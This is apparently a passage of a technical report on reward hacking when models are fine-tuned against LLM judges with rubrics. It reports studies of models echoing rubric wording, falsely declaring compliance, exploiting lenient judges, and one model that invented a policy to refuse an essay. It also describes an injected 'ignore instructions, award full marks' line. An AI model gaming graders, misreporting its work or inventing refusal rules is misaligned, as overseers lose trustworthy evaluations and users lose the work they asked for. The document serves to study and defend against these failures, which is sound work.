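Under the first rubric, the wrong answer scores higher than the hedged one and ties with the confident right one. The judge applied the rubric correctly, because "Give the full 780 mEq" is clear. In a group with six hedged right answers and two confident wrong ones, GRPO would give the wrong ones an advantage of +1.73. Adding the dose criterion puts the hedged answer above the wrong one. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them also stops a wrong answer from getting any credit for its style.

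A confident right answer still scores highest, and for most purposes it should. A doctor who asks for a dose gains nothing from "I'm not certain" if the dose is right, and a model that has become more accurate has less reason to hedge. But neither criterion gives the model a reason to express doubt when it might be wrong. If a customer needs a particular caveat, such as a warning about correcting the acidosis too fast, the safest course is to make that caveat a separate criterion.

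Wording can help the judge apply the dose criterion. The judge prompts in *MetaRubric* (2026) require "substantive correctness, not tone", and one tells the judge not to reward "unsupported certainty". Such instructions are unlikely to be enough alone. GPT-4o rejected a quarter of the hedged correct responses even with the reference answer provided, and the prompting methods tested in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reduced the problem without removing it. Hwang and colleagues also found that warning judges about persuasion helped only partly. When the answer is a single number, a customer can use code to extract the dose and compare it with the reference, so that tone doesn't affect that part of the score.

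## Repeating the rubric's words and declaring compliance

A tuned model can earn credit by mentioning a requirement instead of meeting it. In keyword echoing, the answer uses a criterion's vocabulary without doing what the criterion requires. In self-declared compliance, the answer includes a statement that it has met the requirement, often in a closing checklist. Such statements refer to particular requirements, unlike the general self-praise in the previous section. None of the experiments below ran on a hosted training service.

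### A customer-support example

Suppose a company tunes a model to answer complaints, and one criterion is "shows empathy and offers a next step". A customer writes that the courier has marked a birthday present for Saturday as delivered, but it hasn't arrived. The model could reply in these ways:

| Reply | Empathy | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "We have great empathy for your situation and are committed to offering a clear next step." | named | named |
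| "I'm so sorry, that's the last thing you need before a birthday. Send me your address and we'll get a replacement to you by Friday." | shown | given |
| "I'm so sorry, that's the last thing you need before a birthday. This reply shows empathy and offers a next step." | shown | only claimed |

Only the second reply gives the customer anything to do. It contains neither "empathy" nor "next step", so a keyword check in code would reject it and pass the other two. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the task is to write a one-sentence restaurant review that uses "delicious" at least five times. An answer that only repeats the word passes the keyword rule.

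A model judge should do better than that, but it may still respond more to a criterion's topic than to what it requires. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria without changing the answers. A judge that followed the criteria would reverse its verdict every time. Gemma changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs, and Llama in 32.2%. Matching words would produce this result, since a reversed criterion keeps most of its vocabulary, but so would ignoring the criterion and scoring the answer's general quality. Some of the reversals may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them.

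### How a model learns a rubric it never sees

In a `score_model` job, the rubric is in the judge's prompt, and the tuned model never receives it. The model can still learn to repeat the rubric's words. If replies containing "next step" score higher than otherwise similar replies, training makes the phrase more common, as it did with the planted word "empower" in CHERRL.

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of a rubric a model has absorbed. They put the rubric in the tuned model's own prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 test prompts, and then calculated how probable the same model found those answers without the rubric:

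**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric**

The gap is normally negative. If every token had a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap would be about −0.11. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four of their training runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap kept closing until the end of training in the two runs with the stronger judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped closing around the middle of training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores continued to rise, so after that the model was probably learning to trigger the judge's mistakes rather than to satisfy more of the rubric.

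Those rubrics were specific to each prompt, and the test prompts were new to the model, so it must have learned what such rubrics usually require. A shared rubric makes this much easier. With 300 prompts and 16 answers each, the judge applies a shared criterion 4,800 times in one pass through the file, but a criterion that belongs to a single prompt only 16 times. One empathetic-sounding phrase can earn credit every time the judge applies the shared criterion.

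In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) studied shared rubrics because one flaw can affect a whole training run. They showed each criterion to an attacking model and had it write answers that would score well while violating the criterion's purpose. On average, 46.4% of attempts scored at least 7 out of 10 and were also found by a separate model to violate that purpose. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of those findings, so the true rate could be lower. A model in fine-tuning isn't instructed to exploit the rubric, but it gets far more attempts.

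Prompt-specific rubrics offer less protection against declared compliance, because a model can claim that "all requirements have been met" under any rubric. If the prompt contains the criteria, the model can start copying their wording at the first training step. Instruction-following tasks are close to this case, since the rubric is mostly a list of the user's instructions.

### Meta's AdvancedIF experiment

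The clearest examples of declared compliance come from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long lists of instructions. One model turned each prompt into a rubric, and a judge checked the answer against every criterion. An answer received a reward of 1 if it passed all of them and 0 otherwise.

In early experiments, the tuned model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The judge's reply form ended with a field for whether the answer satisfied all requirements, so these statements in effect supplied the entry for that field.

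He and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human gradings, which raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728 (1 would be perfect agreement). They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off.

In one published comparison, two models were asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the extra criteria added a note after each joke, for example that the joke "meets the counting to 10 requirement". It then listed the instructions it had followed, revised a joke, and repeated the whole set more than once. The model trained with the criteria wrote five jokes, which were about as weak as the other model's, and stopped.

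Another prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the original judge used 14, added the statement "Total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The model trained with the fine-tuned judge made no such claim but still used 10.

The jokes are the only published example of what the added criteria do, because the invitations compare the two judges instead. Although He and colleagues write that the criteria fully addressed the problem, they don't count the artefacts with and without the criteria or report benchmark scores for the two versions. Their headline gain, from 51.4% to 58.1% on the AdvancedIF benchmark with o3-mini as the judge, comes from the whole training method rather than the criteria alone. On IFEval, which uses code to check whether instructions were followed, the score rose only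 from 89.9 to 90.0, although there was little room left to improve.

### Counting the claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, counted them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and four rubric-based reward models, then examined its answers to IFEval's 541 prompts. Two of the reward models, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, came from earlier research and used judges that only read the answers. The other two were versions of their own system, ReVeR, whose judge can also run Python. The table includes the first version of ReVeR.

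| Training reward | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, claiming compliance | Strict accuracy (%) | Loose accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10 | 1 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| ReVeR | 15 | 2 | 76.0 | 79.7 |

Loose accuracy also tests each answer with its first line, last line or text emphasis removed. This raises accuracy by 12.0 points for the Rubric-ARM model but only 2.4 for the untrained one, so most of the extra failures come from what the model wrote around its answer. For example, an answer that must be entirely in capitals fails if a closing sentence in normal case follows it. On a second benchmark, the Rubric-ARM model claimed compliance in 228 of 1,200 answers and failed 63% of the capitalisation requirements, compared with 14 answers and 4% for the untrained model.

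The damage would not have shown up on a general benchmark. The Rubric-ARM model's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a statistical adjustment for style.

According to Liu and Wang, a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading. In one of their examples, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. The Rubric-ARM judge preferred the answer with 13 in all six of its comparisons, while the ReVeR judge counted with a program and chose correctly in all six.

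A lack of tools can't be the whole cause, because the Rubric-RM judge had none either and the model trained with it rarely claimed compliance on IFEval. The systems also differed in how they wrote rubrics and in whether they compared answers or scored them one at a time, and Liu and Wang trained each model only once. The safest choice for a customer is to count letters, words and exclamation marks with a Python grader.

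Not every run produces growing checklists. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts from AdvancedIF and found no trend in answer length. But that run lasted only 50 steps, and in CHERRL, planted self-praise took more than 450 steps to become established.

### How often judges accept a claim

The most direct test would be to add a closing checklist to each answer in a fixed set and count how many verdicts change. No one seems to have published this test, although several studies come close.

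For echoing, the nearest is the test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which naming a concrete item without analysing it was enough to raise the reward. (The next main section covers judges that give credit for a broad match in topic.)

For declared compliance, *RAILS* (2026) tested judges that approve work done by AI agents. It used 30 matched pairs of cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a job. The task, the fix and the wording were identical within each pair, but one job was sound and the other defective. These are the shares of defective jobs that three of the judges approved:

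| Judge | Defective jobs approved |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.0% |

The rate ranged from 0% to 96.7% across judges. No judge approved sound jobs more often than defective ones, as expected, since the text was identical for both. The figures therefore measure how readily a judge accepts a claim without evidence. A judge at 0% also refused the sound jobs, so it hadn't detected the defects.

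*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' stated reasoning in 800 attempts at web tasks and left their actions unchanged. This raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style of the reasoning. In hosted RFT, the judge doesn't receive the tuned model's private reasoning, but the model can include the same invented progress in its answer.

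A customer can run the missing test with 400 judge calls by adding "This response meets all requirements" to 200 existing answers and scoring each answer with and without the sentence. If the sentence consistently raises the score, training could reinforce it. The customer can test echoing the same way, by adding a sentence that names a criterion without satisfying it.

### Instruction injection

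Instruction injection is a different problem, in which the answer contains instructions to the judge. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added a line to essays telling the grading model to ignore its instructions and award full marks. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and one essay gained 16 points.

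A filter that looks for commands could catch such a line, but it would miss "this reply shows empathy" because that is a statement about the answer. Training probably also finds declared compliance more easily, because models already write it occasionally. The untrained model in Liu and Wang's experiment declared compliance in about 1.2% of answers on the second benchmark. They trained with groups of six answers, so at that rate about 7% of groups would contain at least one such claim for GRPO to reinforce.

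### Requiring quoted evidence

One remedy is to make the judge quote the passage that satisfies each criterion before it gives credit. This should help when the required content is missing, because the judge has nothing to quote. It helps less when the response echoes the rubric. For example, a judge could quote "committed to offering a clear next step" from the first support reply and mark the criterion as met.

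The instruction therefore has to specify what counts as evidence. For the support criterion, the judge could quote the words that tell the customer what will happen or what to do, and ignore any sentence that describes the reply itself. The judge prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) says to score concepts instead of exact terms, which protects a good reply that never uses the word "empathy". It also says to give no credit when the judge would have to fill gaps in the reply, which should prevent credit for a promised step that never appears.

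There is little direct evidence that quoting works. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, numbered the sentences of a source document and required judges to cite one for every error they reported. False error reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, or about 14%. But this result covers only judges looking for errors, and a judge looking for reasons to pass an answer might behave differently. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) applies the idea to scoring. It fixes a checklist in advance, has the judge mark each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and sets rules for the evidence that each type of item needs.

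*RAILS* describes a useful variation in which the judge has to name the kind of evidence behind its approval, and code then rejects approvals based on too weak a kind. This requires the judge to report honestly what evidence it relied on, but not to be cautious. A customer could adapt this by having the judge label each quotation "does it" or "claims it", and giving no credit for quotations labeled "claims it".

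A Lambda function can enforce both parts by checking that the quotation occurs in the answer and recalculating the score from the labels. `score_model` is more limited because no code checks the quotations that a judge puts in its `steps` field.

### Removing claims before grading

If the judge never receives the checklist, the checklist can't influence the score. A Lambda function could delete closing self-assessments before it calls the judge. With `score_model`, the customer could have the tuned model return structured data with separate fields for the answer and any notes. The judge's template would then include only the answer field. The model could still claim compliance in the answer field.

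Deleting compliance claims before the judge scores an answer removes the reward for them but doesn't add a penalty. Two answers that differ only in the checklist get the same score, so a model that already adds checklists may keep doing so, and users will still see them. Cutting the last line automatically is also risky, because in a support reply it often contains the next step.

### A criterion against claims

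He and colleagues' approach does add a penalty, but its strength depends on how the customer combines the criteria. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria of equal weight and an answer meets five. A second version has the same content plus a checklist that persuades the judge to credit the other two. The customer then adds a criterion against self-evaluation, which the judge applies correctly:

| Way of calculating the reward | Without checklist | With checklist |
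|---|---|---|
| Share of the original seven | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |
| Share of all eight | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.88 |
| All eight or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the original seven, multiplied by the new criterion | 0.71 | 0 |

With a simple average, the checklist still raises the score because it gains two criteria and loses one. He et al. used all-or-nothing scoring, which removes that advantage. However, an answer that meets five criteria but not all of them then scores the same as one that meets none, so a hard prompt may produce no update. Multiplying avoids both problems.

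The criterion also has to be specific. Roy and colleagues edited their criteria to resist attacks by adding clauses that list what the judge should not reward, capping the score, and making several other changes. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0% and had little effect on agreement between judges. They tested the edits together, so it is unclear how much the clauses alone contributed.

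### When restating requirements helps the user

Some restatements are useful. A support agent who repeats an order number gives the customer a chance to correct it. A buyer comparing bids may ask for a table showing how each one meets the specification. If two instructions conflict, the user needs to know which one the model followed. A blanket ban on self-assessment would penalise all of these, along with the admission "I couldn't fit this into 100 words". The wording from He and colleagues targets *very verbose* self-evaluation, which leaves room for them. A fine-tuning customer could also exempt checklists that the user requested and statements that a requirement was not met.

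In technical work, users often need the model to state what it has done, but that statement may be false. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had models write code for predicting risks in fields such as child welfare. In one answer, the model claimed to rank cases by the risk of a new referral if the agency did not take them up, but its code trained on cases the agency took up as well as those it didn't. In the study's initial set of models, 8.1% of answers made a misleading claim of this kind when the prompt supplied context about the task, compared with 3.8% when it gave no guidance on method. In a newer set of leading models, the rates were 0.15% and 1.1%, respectively.

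Deleting that sentence would have left the code just as wrong and made the user less likely to notice. A better criterion would require every statement about the work to be accurate, and the judge would need the code in its prompt to apply it. If a support model writes that it has issued a refund, a Lambda function can check whether the refund was issued.

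## Criteria credited when only partly met

A tuned model can also gain unearned credit by meeting only half of a criterion. Suppose a medical rubric requires the answer to "recommend stopping ibuprofen and explain the risk to the kidneys". An answer that only recommends stopping ibuprofen should get no credit because it meets just one of the two conditions, but a lenient judge may give it full credit. Training then does little to teach the model to explain the risk.

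Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of this problem. None of the training ran on a hosted service.

### Four runs with two judges

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

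A judge's size did not predict its leniency well. In the tests before training, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly gave credit in 5.0% of medical judgments and 5.7% of science judgments, almost as rarely as the 120B version. Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 37.1% of medical judgments and 31.0% of science judgments.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the tuned model's answers to 300 test prompts. Both the training judge and the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded each criterion.

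### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit gained during training was undeserved. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. A new credit counts as incorrect only if all three panel judges reject it.

**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

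The table applies this to one answer to the bicarbonate question. The verdicts and the last two criteria are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | credit | credit | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | no credit | credit | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | no credit | credit | 0 of 3 |
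| Names a complication of rapid correction | 3 | no credit | credit | 1 of 3 |
| Recommends repeating the blood test | 3 | no credit | no credit | 0 of 3 |

The three newly credited criteria have a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the explanation, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the complication would also count as incorrect and the rate would be 58%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the published rates conservative. In the study, the numerator and denominator were sums over all 300 prompts.

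### Results under the two judges

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the newly awarded credit was undeserved. The judge's false positive rate before training was far lower, at 10.3%, partly because that rate is a share of all judgments, including those that deny credit.

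Some of the rise could come from slowing progress. When the model goes from failing to meeting fewer criteria between checkpoints, verdicts that flip by chance make up a larger share of the new credit. The runs with GPT-OSS-120B showed no such rise, but they also kept improving for longer.

The model trained with GPT-4o-mini did improve at first. In medicine, its average reward from the panel rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, so it kept most of its real gain.

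HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed a similar pattern for the medical runs:

| Training judge | Before training | Best score | Score at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4 | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4 | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 |

Mahmoud and colleagues write that the first model lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but by their scores the loss was about 19%. The weaker judge did more harm by limiting improvement than by causing this loss. At step 450, the model trained with it had gained 6.3 points, compared with 10.2 for the other model.

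Tuning a larger model didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Both earned higher rewards from the panel than the 7B model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

*Rubric Dropout* found the same divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, newer Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave the 8B model credit that Claude rejected on 40.4% of criteria in a medical test and 37.3% in a science test. Claude's scores fell from their peaks by about 3 points on the medical test and more than 20 points on the science test.

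The study's remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns credit every time. With about 50% of the criteria ignored, the undeserved credit fell to 37.2% in medicine and 29.5% in science.

### Three ways to give too much credit

To find out why the judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and described the failure in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The criteria and answers in this table are invented.

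| Failure | Criterion | What the answer says | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | "Recommends stopping ibuprofen and explains the risk to the kidneys" | "Stop taking ibuprofen." | 36.0% |
| Infers content the answer doesn't state | "States that the patient must not drive after taking the sedative" | "The sedative will make you drowsy for several hours." | 34.6% |
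| Accepts a near or merely topical match | "Recommends repeating the potassium test within 24 hours" | "Your electrolytes will need monitoring." | 29.4% |

In most of the compound cases, the answer met one condition and missed another. In a few, it listed fewer items than the criterion required. In about half of the inferred cases, the answer never made the required claim, and in the rest it made the claim without a required reason or qualifier. In the loose matches, the judge usually checked only the general topic, but it sometimes accepted a different concept, as if an answer about type 1 diabetes could satisfy a criterion about type 2.

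The grading prompt explicitly instructed the judges to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them. Crediting such criteria when they were only partly met was still the most common failure, so a customer can't rely on that instruction alone.

More recent judges make the same kind of mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a coding task in which a criterion required the model to merge similar tests into parameterised ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, found some parameterised tests, missed the repetitive ones that remained, and gave credit.

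GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, across subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect basic limits of rubric grading, not the weaknesses of one model. If so, a better judge would make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them, and rewriting a criterion (for example, by splitting a compound one) should help with either judge.

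That conclusion needs more evidence. Both judges are OpenAI models. The instructions for describing each failure also forbade mentioning the subject matter, which would make medical and scientific failures look more alike. The types also overlap, since the ibuprofen answer could equally count as a claim without its required reason.

### How false credit stops learning

If two of eight sampled answers explain the risk to the kidneys but the judge credits all eight for that criterion, the two complete answers gain no advantage from their explanation.

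In a run described in *OPD Before RL*, the judge was commonly crediting partly met criteria by step 600. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers received full credit on the rubric, so the rubric scores no longer separated them. The researchers regraded answers with a stricter prompt that required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. The average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new prompt also ruled out credit for answers that merely claimed to meet a criterion, so the quotation requirement may account for only part of the drop.

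Grading every criterion in one call, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, can make a small judge more lenient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a separate call for each criterion. With a single call, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct marked criteria as met more often at every position in the rubric, especially early and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B's grading changed much less. A customer with a very small judge may therefore get stricter grading from separate calls, though they cost more.

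### How reliable the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on 200 prompts. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. A perfect score is 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel judges | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
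| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, there is no strong reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B could come from errors by the panel.

The results for GPT-4o-mini are more certain, because it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate rose during training. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from models trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. All three panel judges might share a weakness that such training exposes.

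Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each combination of model, subject and judge only once, so their confidence intervals measure variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs. The runs with larger models and the results from *Rubric Dropout* make it unlikely that the rise under GPT-4o-mini was a fluke, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### When to stop training

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a judge. They track the gap between the tuned model's log-probabilities with and without the rubric, which they call the self-internalization gap (described in the section on rubric echoing).

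In a test on the three sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, stopping at the gap's best point would have given a panel reward at most 0.13 points below that of the ideal checkpoint, on a 100-point scale. Stopping where GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked would have given a reward 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

Calculating the gap requires the tuned model's log-probability for every token of a finished answer, under a prompt that didn't produce that answer. A customer using a hosted model may not be able to get these values. If the interface returns log-probabilities only for text the model is generating, the customer can get them for the prompt with the rubric but not for the prompt without it. A customer who can download the tuned weights could calculate both.

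The alternative is to have a stronger judge grade a sample of answers at each checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. At that ratio, grading 300 answers with Sonnet costs about as much as grading 6,000 with GPT-4o-mini, which is somewhat more than the 4,800 graded in one training pass over 300 prompts with 16 answers each.

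The same experiment suggests trying the rubric in the model's prompt before any training. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained 7B model earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest reward that training achieved without the rubric in the prompt. These rubrics often state the facts that an answer should contain, so much of the difference comes from giving the model the answers. A customer with one general rubric for all prompts couldn't expect such a large gain, but could test the idea easily.

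### Whether a stronger judge is enough

Other experiments also found that better judges are harder to exploit, but not that a better judge ends the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school arithmetic with judges that had no reference answer. Across 12 judge-model pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end.

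The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, initially accepted 16% of one model's wrong answers, rising to 47% late in training. For the other model, the rate rose from 22% to 54%. In one example, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. This resembles crediting a compound criterion that is only partly met, because most of the answer was right and the judge missed the error.

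Judges of similar size also differed greatly in how many wrong answers they accepted. With the same tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47% of wrong answers late in training, Llama-3.1-8B 76%, and OLMo-2-7B 89%.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found the same problem in larger, proprietary models (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They averaged eight verdicts for each answer, but averaging reduces noise, not bias. An even weaker judge led to faster hacking.

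Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to also criticise its own solutions, and gave the judge each criticism along with the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer declined as training continued. A Lambda function could prompt a second model to list what an answer leaves out before the judge grades it. This would be simpler than their setup, in which the critic improved during training.

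Accuracy on a fixed set of answers isn't enough to choose a judge by. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a fine-tuned mathematics checker with the model it came from. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but on hard problems the model trained against it learned to exploit it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original checker.

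Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

**exposure = how often the model produces a trick × how often the judge accepts it**

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model began with the trick that had the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The tricks were near-empty answers that the researchers had first taught the model to produce occasionally, so the results may not carry over fully to rubrics. But half-met criteria probably have high exposure even without such training, because models often leave out a reason or a qualifier.

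It also matters whether a judge's errors lean towards giving credit. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit more than four times as often as it wrongly withheld it, and its exploitation rates were also higher in that subject. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a checker that erred towards giving credit, using a task where the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. In every repeat run, training with this checker produced a lower true reward than training with an exact checker.

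A stronger judge doesn't always make a visible difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on all four of their tests, but Qwen3-1.7B scored almost the same with either judge when each gave true-or-false verdicts.

### Reasoning judges

A judge that reasons at length before each verdict might read more carefully and credit fewer half-met criteria. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning judges on general requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, either with or without reasoning, and then used them as judges.

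Every judge without reasoning, from 1.7B to 14B parameters, led to severe reward hacking, and larger judges only delayed it. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its agreement with that model but did not prevent the hacking.

Models trained with the reasoning judges scored increasingly well with GPT-OSS-120B, which had played no direct part in their training. But the most successful one, a tuned Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive both its training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. Asked for an essay about personal habits, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text, invented such a policy, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers found this strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected, and several changes to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions failed to stop it.

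Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B, as the stronger judge in their experiment. The low exploitation rates they found with it may depend on how long they trained. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, scores began to climb steeply only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' 7B medical run with GPT-4o-mini ended at step 475. The two studies used different training settings, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

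Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning could be a disadvantage. They trained Qwen3 judges to choose the better of two stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, models tuned with judges that answered immediately turned out better. Larger judges generally helped.

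Raychev and colleagues used a different training method for each kind of judge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The final ratings also came from a model that answered without reasoning, which may have favoured the judges that didn't reason. A limited check with another evaluator was inconclusive.

The evidence so far doesn't show that reasoning alone stops judges from crediting partly met criteria. None of these experiments trained a model with o3-mini, the reasoning model among Microsoft's judges, as the judge. A customer could compare o3-mini with GPT-4o by taking 100 answers that fully meet a compound criterion, deleting the part that meets one of its conditions, and counting how often each judge still gives credit. The test is worth repeating on answers from a late checkpoint, because a judge that grades ordinary answers well may do much worse on answers from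 a model trained to satisfy it.

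## Judges from the same model family as the tuned model

Microsoft's two judges, o3-mini and GPT-4o, are both OpenAI models, as are the models its customers tune with them. A judge may score answers too highly when they come from its own family, the related models developed by one company. Researchers have measured this self-preference on fixed sets of answers, including on rubric criteria. It is much less clear whether self-preference makes reward hacking worse during training.

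### Why the pairing is common

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could choose judges from only nine models, all of them OpenAI's. The company's sample `score_model` configuration uses o4-mini as the judge. o4-mini was also the only model customers could tune, so anyone who copied the sample used o4-mini to grade a tuned version of itself. Customers could combine several judges in a multigrader, but only from the same nine models.

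Amazon's customers have more freedom, because a Lambda function can call a judge from another company. They may still choose a judge from the tuned model's family, such as a Qwen model to grade Qwen3 32B or another Nova model to grade Nova 2 Lite.

Researchers often use a judge from the tuned model's own family to save money. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) first ran a separate judge on 32 processors, alongside the 32 used for training. Having the tuned model grade itself freed the judge's processors and cut the time per training step by 25% to 35%. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) add in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that such judges are also worth studying because a company training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use.

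### Three ways a related judge could go wrong

A related judge could favour text that it wrote or that reads like its own. It could also share the tuned model's factual errors and so accept them as true. Similar training data could also have given both models the same preferences among answers, including a preference for habits that users don't value.

Factual errors that the judge shares with the tuned model need a different remedy from the judge's preference for that model's style. Suppose the tuned model wrongly recommends giving the patient in the bicarbonate example the full 780 mEq at once. If the criterion is "recommends a safe starting dose", a judge that makes the same error gives credit. If the criterion is "recommends about 150 mEq", the judge only has to compare the answer with the stated dose. Stating the dose doesn't remove the judge's preference for the answer's style.

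### Recognising its own text

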